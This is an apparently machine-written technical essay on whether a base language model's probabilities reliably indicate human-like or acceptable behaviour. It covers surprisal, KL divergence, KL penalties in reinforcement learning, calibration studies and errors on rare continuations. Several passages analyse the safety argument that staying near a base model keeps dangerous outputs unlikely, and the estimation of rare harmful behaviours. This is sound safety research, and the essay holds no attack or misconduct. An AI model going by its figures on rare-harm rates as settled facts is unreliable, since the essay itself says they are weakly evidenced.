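# Whether a base model's probabilities are a trustworthy measure of human-like or acceptable behaviour

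## What a base model's probability is, and what people infer from it

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers gather a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and adjust a neural network until it predicts each next piece of that writing as well as it can. Chatbot behaviours such as following instructions or refusing certain requests mostly come from later training. Because a base model's probabilities derive from human writing, researchers often read them as a sign of what a person would say or do. Many developers also train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well, and penalise it for moving away from the base model's probabilities. They use this penalty partly in the hope that a model that stays close to human text will also behave safely.

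Whether the probabilities can bear that weight depends on what they are probabilities of.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" are likely and "refrigerator" is not. The model estimates these probabilities by generalising from other contexts. In simple cases this amounts to counting what followed the same words elsewhere, but most contexts of any length appear nowhere even on the whole web, because people keep writing new sentences.

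To score a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with a toy model that they build from 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. Their model looks back only one word, whereas a modern one uses everything in its context, but the multiplication is the same. Here is "I want English food", with the surprisal of each token alongside:

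| Token | Probability | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (end of sentence) | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 | 10.39 |

The last token marks the end of the sentence. It is needed for the probabilities of all possible sentences to add up to 1, so that the model's next-token probabilities form a single distribution over all finite strings. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) defines a language model as such a distribution.

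Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so less probable text has higher surprisal. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why the values in the right-hand column are added. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and a difference of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000.

Nearly two thirds of this sentence's surprisal comes from the word "English". Replacing it with "Chinese" lowers the total to 8.57 nats, which makes the sentence about six times as probable. The word "want" occurs 927 times in the queries, but "Chinese" follows it only six times and "English" only once. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the difference is cultural rather than linguistic, in that more people are looking for Chinese food than for English food. This is a small and harmless example of the inference at issue,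 from a number about text to a claim about the people who wrote it.

Log loss is the average surprisal that a model assigns to real text. For the sentence above, it is 10.39 divided by five tokens, or about 2.1 nats per token. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, reduces this average over an enormous quantity of text, and developers use it as their main measure of a base model's quality. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that the loss on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If those figures use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.8 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 45% on average (a geometric mean). The loss cannot reach zero because nobody's writing is perfectly predictable, and OpenAI does not know how low it can go.

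*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes lower surprisal, in passing, as reflecting what a person or the model considers more "natural" or "expected". That is a reasonable gloss for a single word in a fixed context, but longer text needs more care because surprisal accumulates. An ordinary paragraph of 100 tokens, at 0.8 nats each, has a total surprisal of 80 nats and therefore a probability of about 2 in 10³⁵. Its probability is this low only because a great many other paragraphs would have done as well.

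### The probability of a string and the probability of a behaviour

People who ask what a model or a person would do usually want to know about a type of behaviour, such as whether the reply is an apology or contains a lie, rather than about one exact string. Many strings can count as the same behaviour, and the behaviour's probability is the sum of those strings' probabilities.

A base model's most probable string may not be an example of its most probable behaviour. Suppose that, in some context, a model could apologise in 40 different wordings, each with a probability of 0.5%, or make a joke in only one wording, with a probability of 5%. The joke is ten times as probable as any single wording of the apology. But the total probability of an apology is 40 × 0.5% = 20%, four times that of the joke.

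*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where the usual method was to pick the answer string with the highest probability. If a model spreads its probability over "computer" and "PC" and only "computer" is on the list, the right answer can lose to a worse one that has no synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect as the probability of the whole group of synonyms minus the probability of the listed string. For a single apology in the example, that is 20% minus 0.5%, so scoring one wording misses almost all of the behaviour's probability. The remaining 75% in the example belongs to strings that are neither apologies nor the joke. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps a separate category for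 such strings, which is useful because a comparison between two behaviours can look decisive even when most of the probability lies elsewhere.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of finding rare model behaviours, defines the probability of a behaviour as p(S) = Σ p(y), where S is the set of strings that show the behaviour and the sum runs over every string y in S. Nobody can list all the strings, so the direct way to estimate the sum is to sample replies and count those that show the behaviour. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million short replies from a small model for each of 20 prompts, enough that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would turn up about 500 times. They chose behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as using a profane word. For deception or cruelty, somebody has to decide which strings count, and p(S) depends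 on that decision.

Work on safety usually concerns behaviours in this sense. For instance, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a given query produces a target behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. It uses the highest probabilities observed to forecast what will happen over up to a thousand times more queries.

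### KL divergence and its two directions

The comparisons so far concern one model. To say how far apart two distributions are, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over samples drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each sample is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If P is producing the text and an observer is unsure whether the source is P or Q, the KL divergence is the average weight of evidence for P that the observer will collect.

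The order matters. Suppose a cashier hands someone too much change, and in human accounts of this situation 10% of people keep the money and 90% return it. A model gives 0.1% to keeping it and 99.9% to returning it. Averaging over the human accounts,

KL(human || model) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats

Averaging over the model's outputs instead,

KL(model || human) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9) ≈ 0.10 nats

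The first figure is larger because one in ten human accounts describes an outcome to which the model gives only a hundredth of that probability, and each of those accounts adds a lot to the divergence. The same discrepancy barely affects the second figure, because the model almost never produces that outcome. The divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to something the first can produce.

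Pretraining reduces KL(human text || model). *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) sets out why. The expected loss equals the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability) plus the KL divergence from the text to the model. Training cannot change the entropy of what people have written, so any fall in the loss is a fall in the KL divergence. But the entropy is also the lowest possible loss, and OpenAI cannot determine its value. Developers can therefore tell from the loss that a model has come closer to human text, but not how far away it still is. Because the loss is averaged over human text, pretraining penalises a model mainly for giving low probability to things that people write.

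Reinforcement learning turns the order round. Here the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its actions are the tokens it writes. The policy produces its own text, receives a reward for it, and pays a penalty in proportion to KL(policy || base model). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

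maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) )

where x is the prompt, y is a reply drawn from the policy π, R is the reward, and π_ref is the reference model, the one the policy has to stay near. In words, the policy should earn as much reward as it can on average, minus a charge for every nat of divergence, and β sets the price. The reference is normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. That may be a true base model or one with some tuning already behind it; Shah and colleagues' experiments include both.

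The penalty is calculated on strings, so it increases when a policy loses variety as well as when its behaviour changes. In the apology example, if a policy always apologises but uses the 40 wordings in their original proportions, the penalty is ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. If it always apologises in the same words, the penalty is ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats.

How strongly the penalty holds a policy back depends on β. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. The best policy's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. With β at 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a reply's odds relative to another by e¹⁰, the same factor of about 22,000 as before. With β at 1, the factor is only 2.7. Shah and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1, so "close to the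 base model" can describe very different policies.

Developers have had several motives for the penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, it is meant to limit drift away from normal language, over-optimisation of a reward that only approximates what the developers want, and the forgetting of earlier abilities. The safety argument, set out most clearly in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), is that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base model, a policy with a small KL divergence from that model should keep that outcome unlikely. The paper goes on to criticise this argument. It also said that all cutting-edge language models in 2024 had such a penalty, which is no longer true. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference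 model. Closeness to the starting model remains relevant without a penalty, since Lambert also describes evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near its starting point anyway.

### The four links

The reasoning that leads from a base model's probability to confidence in a trained model's conduct has four links:

1. The model's probability for a continuation matches the frequency with which human text continues that way.
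2. The frequency of something in text matches the frequency with which people do it.
3. What people do is acceptable, in the sense of morally or socially permissible conduct.
4. A policy that stays close to the base model inherits these properties.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. OpenAI's loss figures, for example, bear only on the first link, and even that link could hold for some sets of cases and not others. In the calculation above about the cashier's mistake, the first link failed because the model gave 0.1% to something that made up 10% of the accounts. Even if the model predicted the accounts perfectly, the second link could fail, because people who return the money may be much keener to write about it than people who pocket it. And if the accounts were a fair record and most people did keep the money, that would show that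 keeping it is normal, but not that it is right. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter made the same point about safety in an aside: "normal does not imply safe, of course".

The fourth link is about what optimisation does to a distribution, so it can fail even when the base model accurately reflects people who mostly behave well. Suppose the base model gives a 10% probability to keeping the money, exactly matching how often people keep it, and the reward happens to favour keeping it. A policy that always keeps the money diverges from the base model by ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.1, the penalty for that divergence is 0.23 units of reward.

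## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

Most of the evidence on the first link, from a model's probability to the frequency of text, concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A model that has 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

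### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The most basic kind of calibration is next-token calibration. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then across a body of text, the tokens it gives a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time. A model could pass this test while ignoring the context, by giving every token its overall frequency in the language. It would then give "refrigerator" the same probability after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" as after "She put the milk back in the". This failure would show up in the model's log loss but not in a calibration test. Next-token calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model's probability for one rare token in one context is accurate, and weaker evidence for a long string, over which small errors can accumulate.

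Confidence calibration concerns only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. In a multiple-choice test, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens A, B, C and D. Among the questions where the highest of these is 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time, however the model divides the other 30%. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is never the top choice, so a model can have good confidence calibration even if such low probabilities are inaccurate.

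Semantic calibration is the same property for answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It is the most relevant kind of calibration for questions about behaviour because it uses the probability of a type of reply rather than of an exact string. But it still concerns only the most probable group.

Accuracy on each individual sequence is a much stronger property than the kinds of calibration above, and none of them implies it. This accuracy requires the model's probability for a continuation in a given context to equal the frequency with which human text would continue that way. Anyone who reads a base model's "1 in 10,000" as a fact about one particular rare act is assuming this property. Nobody can check it directly, because most long contexts occur at most once.

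### Calibration is an average

Suppose a model gives some event a probability of 0.0001 in each of ten million contexts. The true rate is 0.00005 in 99% of those contexts and 0.00505 in the other 1%.

| Contexts | Number | Model's probability | True rate | Events expected by the model | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 990 | 495 |
| Unusual | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 10 | 505 |
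| All | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, but in the unusual contexts, where slightly more than half of the events happen, its probability is about fifty times too low. If the event is a dangerous act, someone who relies on the model's average calibration will underestimate the risk in those contexts.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure, would barely register the problem even if someone computed it only on the unusual contexts. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. For the unusual contexts, the gap is 0.00505 − 0.0001, or about 0.005, which would be an excellent score, since good base models score around 0.05 on multiple-choice questions. The score is low because the measure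 uses differences, but for rare events the ratio is what matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in passing that AI systems can take actions at very low probabilities, and that standard calibration metrics will not detect them.

The error increases log loss only slightly. A model that could tell the two kinds of context apart would lower its loss by about 0.00016 nats per context. Loss on general text is typically around 2 nats per token, so this is an improvement of about one part in 12,000.

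### Why predicting text should produce calibrated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are usually calibrated about more than single tokens, which does not obviously follow from training on next tokens. They sampled 50 replies to each question in proportion to the model's probabilities, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

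Their explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose that, on the questions where a model's confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple correction is available. On those questions, multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 0.64, then rescale so that the total is 1. The group's share falls to 60%, the wordings within it keep their relative probabilities, and the log loss falls by

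0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats per question

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration on a set of questions if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its log loss on them. Pretraining aims to reduce log loss, so a badly calibrated base model would be one whose training had missed an easy improvement. They assume rather than prove that training doesn't miss such improvements, although earlier work proves something similar for simpler networks.

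The gain is easy to obtain only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own replies will divide among the groups. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" replies less probable as a group, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording of the reply is settled. It does not need to be able to predict the correct answer. Predicting its own replies is easy for "What is the capital of France?" and hard for a mathematical problem on which the model first writes out its reasoning, because the final answer depends on reasoning that does not exist yet.

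Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly. They had no reason to expect this of models that reason first, or of models whose later training optimised something other than log loss. They tested open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The test questions were trivia (TriviaQA), harder factual questions (SimpleQA), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2). Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a clear difference to calibration. Weak models were wrong more often, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

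When the same base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, but its share was often well below 100%.

The researchers also tested this condition directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small add-on for each to predict the model's eventual answers directly from a GSM8K question. The models were well calibrated where the add-on could match their spread of answers. Both the add-on's predictions and the model's calibration were worst for written reasoning at every size and for full-sentence replies from the smallest model. The test has only 15 data points from one collection of questions, but it is hard to see why this pattern would appear if the explanation were wrong.

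### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early paper to document that a model's calibration got worse after training on human feedback. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

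For open-weight models, outsiders can make the comparison themselves. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally see. These are the expected calibration errors:

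| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% between the first column and the last, but the calibration error more than tripled. Most of that increase came from the tuning and only a little from the chat format.

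Reinforcement learning can make a calibrated model overconfident because a reward for correct answers, unlike log loss, does not favour calibrated probabilities. Suppose that, on some type of question, a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and each is right that often. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, sampling in those proportions gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.6. The reward therefore favours giving A a probability of 100%, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

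A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. By the exact solution in the previous section, the best policy at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. This policy diverges from the base model by only about 0.26 nats. A policy can therefore stay very close to a calibrated base model and still lose most of that model's calibration, which is a problem for the fourth link as well as the first.

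Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained to minimise log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version was badly miscalibrated after further training by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, they write that instruction-tuning procedures in general break calibration. That seems too broad given their own result for supervised fine-tuning. Calibration probably depends on the training objective rather than on tuning itself.

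If so, a different reward might help. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding correct replies for agreeing with the model's other replies to the same question, and incorrect replies for disagreeing with them. Agreement among replies would then be a better sign that the answer is right.

### Sampling from a distribution on request

Researchers also use "calibration" for the ability to sample from a distribution that a prompt describes, for example by picking a random digit from 0 to 9. This skill differs from predicting human text, and being good at prediction can make a model worse at it. If people who write down a "random" number tend to choose 7, a base model that predicts them well will choose 7 too often. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that such habits in the training data explain why models favour 7 and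 42.

Post-training made the bias much worse in the two models whose probabilities Gu and colleagues examined directly. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B gave every digit a probability between about 5% and 14%, while the post-trained versions gave a single digit 66% and 69% respectively.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models, most of them large, to draw numbers from 15 standard distributions. When 1,000 numbers were requested one at a time in separate prompts, ten models matched none of the distributions and the other matched one. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, and so could take its earlier choices into account, the best model matched six distributions and the median model matched one. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested a simpler case, asking models to answer "1" with a given probability. The rate at which they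 answered "1" was close to a step function of the requested probability. A model may therefore state correctly that 10% of people would keep a cashier's extra change, yet not keep it in 10% of its own replies.

Fine-tuning improves this considerably. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, most of them already instruction-tuned. They trained the models on requests for numbers from 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. One method supplied the full set of target probabilities for each token. The other trained on random draws from the target distribution, with the same log loss as in pretraining. Both reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four. The second method's success supports the view that log loss teaches a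 model to match a distribution, provided that the training examples come from that distribution.

Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. For open-ended requests such as naming a random city, the original Qwen3-14B put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After training with full target probabilities, it spread that 90% over an average of 536 tokens, and the proportion of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49%. Most models also predicted ordinary text as well as before or slightly better, so the training had not just flattened their probabilities. But scores on GSM8K fell substantially, and the two Llama models gave less varied answers than before.

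Baldelli and colleagues also found a rare failure that has little effect on their summary figures. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B was supposed to draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and once produced a number around 10³¹. True draws from that distribution exceed 6 less than once in 10,000 times. Using a median is a sensible way to keep one such number from dominating a comparison, but two models with similar scores can still differ greatly in their worst outputs.

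### Familiar questions and leading answers

The strongest results for base models come with conditions that matter for rare text. Strictly, Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies only to questions from the same distribution as the training data. They suggest that pretraining data is varied enough that models behave as if trained on the test questions, provided the questions and prompt style are reasonably familiar. They would not expect the same of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. How well calibration holds up in less familiar contexts has to be tested separately.

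A model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, but in their account only if it is easy to recognise which set a question belongs to. Trivia and arithmetic are easy to tell apart, but the unusual 1% of contexts in the earlier example may be hard to recognise. If so, the argument does not rule out the model's probabilities being fifty times too low there.

Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration to extend from the leading answer to every possible answer, because when there are many possible answers, a model would have too many potential corrections to learn from its training data. Their experiments do not test calibration for the less likely answers either. A type of reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in about 0.5% of sets of 50 samples, or around 50 times over 10,000 questions, but the scoring uses only the largest group of replies for each question.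 The results are therefore good evidence about a base model's leading answer to a familiar kind of question, but almost no evidence about its small probabilities.

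## Rare, unusual and impossible continuations

A base model's small probabilities could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, and training does little to correct them. Suppose that, in some type of context, an event really happens once in a million times, while a model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The model is wrong by a factor of 100, but the extra log loss in each context is only

KL(truth || model) = 0.000001 × ln(0.000001/0.0001) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.9999) ≈ 0.000094 nats

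If the model's loss is about 2 nats per token, correcting this error would reduce it by one part in 21,000.

### What an error on a rare event costs

The cost of an error depends heavily on how common the event is. In each row of this table, the model is wrong by a factor of 100:

| True rate | Model's probability | Extra loss per context, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00036 |
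| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000094 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000036 |

The error in the first row, the earlier cashier example, increases log loss nearly 4,000 times as much as the overestimate in the third row. The second and third rows have the same two numbers swapped, and the underestimate in the second increases the loss about four times as much as the overestimate in the third. Log loss therefore penalises a model more for ruling out real possibilities than for admitting false ones.

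The way training works leads to the same conclusion. After each prediction, training shifts the raw score of every candidate token in proportion to the outcome (1 if that token came next, 0 if it did not) minus the probability the model gave it. Averaged over many contexts, the shift is proportional to the token's true rate minus the model's probability. If a token comes next one time in a million and the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the gap is about 0.0001. If a token comes next 40% of the time and the model gives it 50%, the gap is 0.1, so the pressure to correct the error is a thousand times stronger.

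Enough data can still correct a small probability. Since KL divergence is the average weight of evidence per context, it takes about 49,000 contexts of the same type before the evidence favours the true rate over the model's by 100 to 1. A training set with trillions of tokens contains far more examples than that of many everyday situations, but it may contain only a handful of an unusual one. The model's probability in the unusual situation then depends mostly on how it generalises from other situations.

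### Sentences that nobody has written before

No training set is large enough to cover every situation, because language is too varied. If a writer had ten reasonable choices for each word of a 20-word sentence, there would be 10²⁰ possible sentences. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which could hold fewer than one in 100 million of those sentences.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next phrase will be new is roughly the share of a collection made up of phrases that occur only once. This works because a phrase removed at random from the collection will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. If 3 million out of 10 million three-word phrases occur only once, the next phrase has about a 30% chance of being new.

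LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied this estimate to part of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For phrases of three or more words, the chance of finding a new one was still significant after more than 10 million samples. They think new sentences will probably keep appearing in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text now available for training.

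Counting how often sentences have appeared cannot separate good new sentences from bad ones. LeBrun and colleagues contrast a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park full of Diet Coke with a string of half-English gibberish. Both have probably never appeared before, so each has a count of zero, but most people would say the first is far more probable. A model has to generalise to get such differences right.

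### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues created an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 1.5 million web sentences. They then treated its output as the language, so the model's probabilities were the true ones by definition. They drew a million sentences from this language to train new models and another 500,000 to test them. The new models were two sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

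The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Some average shortfall is unavoidable, because in log probability it equals KL(truth || model), which is positive for any imperfect model. The trend with rarity is more informative, and sentence length alone doesn't explain it. Rare sentences tend to be long, so errors accumulate over more tokens, but the errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length.

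When the researchers increased the training data to 30 million sentences, the errors fell at first and then levelled off across most of the distribution. GPT-2 models pretrained by OpenAI showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the artificial language. In another test, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same million sentences. After about five passes, it gave nearly correct probabilities to those sentences, including the rare ones, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. Accuracy on the training text is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities for new text are accurate.

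Probabilities add up to 1, so a shortfall in one place implies an excess elsewhere. The excess was not in the common sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues looked for it by applying 30 random edits in succession to each test sentence. Each edit swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token, and the process produced 15 million damaged strings. The model gave too much probability to heavily damaged strings and to strings of randomly chosen tokens.

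Log loss does little to stop a model from overestimating the probability of damaged strings. If a model draws its sentences from the true language 99% of the time and produces random typing the other 1%, its extra loss is at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per sentence. But if a damaged string has a true probability of 1 in 10⁶⁰ and random typing would produce it with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 10⁵², which is 100 million times too high.

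The small probabilities in this experiment were thus too low for unusual but genuine sentences and too high for broken ones. Both errors narrow the gap between the two groups, which makes low probability a less reliable sign that no human would write something.

It is unclear how far the result applies to current models. The largest model in the experiment, GPT-2 Large, has fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the work with a much larger one. LeBrun and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial language may be less structured than a natural one. They suspect that this made the models' task easier, since the errors were larger when they made the language more predictable.

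Some similar evidence comes from outside language. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models that generate graphs. On one dataset, it compared how patterns ranked by frequency in the training data and in the output. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 for common patterns but only 0.42 for rare ones, and some rare patterns never appeared in the output.

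These experiments compare a model's probabilities with a known truth. Estimating how often a model produces a rare harmful output is a separate problem. Even for that problem, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) claims accuracy only for rates that direct sampling could confirm.

### Rare tokens in a model's own text

For much larger models, the closest evidence concerns what happens after a model has written something rare and has to continue from it. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters for a property called entropy calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if

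average surprisal of the model's own text = average surprisal of human text

where both sides use the model's own probabilities. The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on human stories but its own stories average 3.5 nats, its stories are less predictable than people's stories are, judged by the same probabilities. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive. Both sides are averages, so a model could pass this test and still be wrong about individual strings.

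The entropy of text generated by base models mostly does not match their log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens of a human text and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token started close to the log loss but kept rising as the models wrote more, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

The likely cause is that errors accumulate. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of a human text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own tokens, including any bad ones. If it gives implausible tokens a total probability of 0.1% at each step, this adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the log loss, but 64% of texts with 1,024 tokens will contain at least one. From then on, the model is continuing a text that no person would have written, so further mistakes become more likely. *Entropy-Aligned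 Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total mismatch between entropy and loss. This limit grows faster than the length of the text, so in the worst case a very accurate next-token predictor could still write poor long texts.

#### Why scale helps so slowly

To find out whether the problem will disappear in larger models, Cao and colleagues first analysed a toy model. It memorises m tokens drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, with α near 1, and a smaller α gives rare words a larger share of the text. The toy model then generates tokens at random from those it has memorised, and it fails if it produces one that it saw only once. The chance of failure at each step is again the Good–Turing quantity, the share of training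 tokens that occurred only once.

The tokens that occur about once are those with a probability near 1/m. Since probability falls in proportion to 1/i^α, such tokens are found around rank m^(1/α), and there are roughly m^(1/α) of them. Their share of the m training tokens is therefore roughly

m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −0.33, and doubling the training data reduces the chance of a bad token by about 21%. If α is 1, the exponent is zero and more data hardly helps, because some of the tokens that had occurred once now occur again, but new tokens replace them just as quickly. Actual language models do much more than count words, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the ideas in a text have a similar distribution, so a larger training set always adds more things that appear only once.

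They then measured the error, which is the gap between entropy and log loss, in four families of base models: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia. The fitted exponents show how this error changes with the number of parameters.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
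| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The positive prediction for Wikipedia means in practice that no improvement is expected. It should not be taken literally, because with α below 1 the probabilities in an unlimited vocabulary could not add up to 1. The predictions are otherwise fairly close to the results, and they correctly imply that larger models improve faster on code than on prose. But three datasets provide only suggestive evidence for the explanation.

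An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to m^(−0.10). Making the error ten times smaller takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as much data, because (10¹⁰)^(−0.10) = 1/10. Doubling the data reduces the error by only 7%. With an exponent of −0.33, as predicted for code, a tenfold improvement takes about a thousand times as much data.

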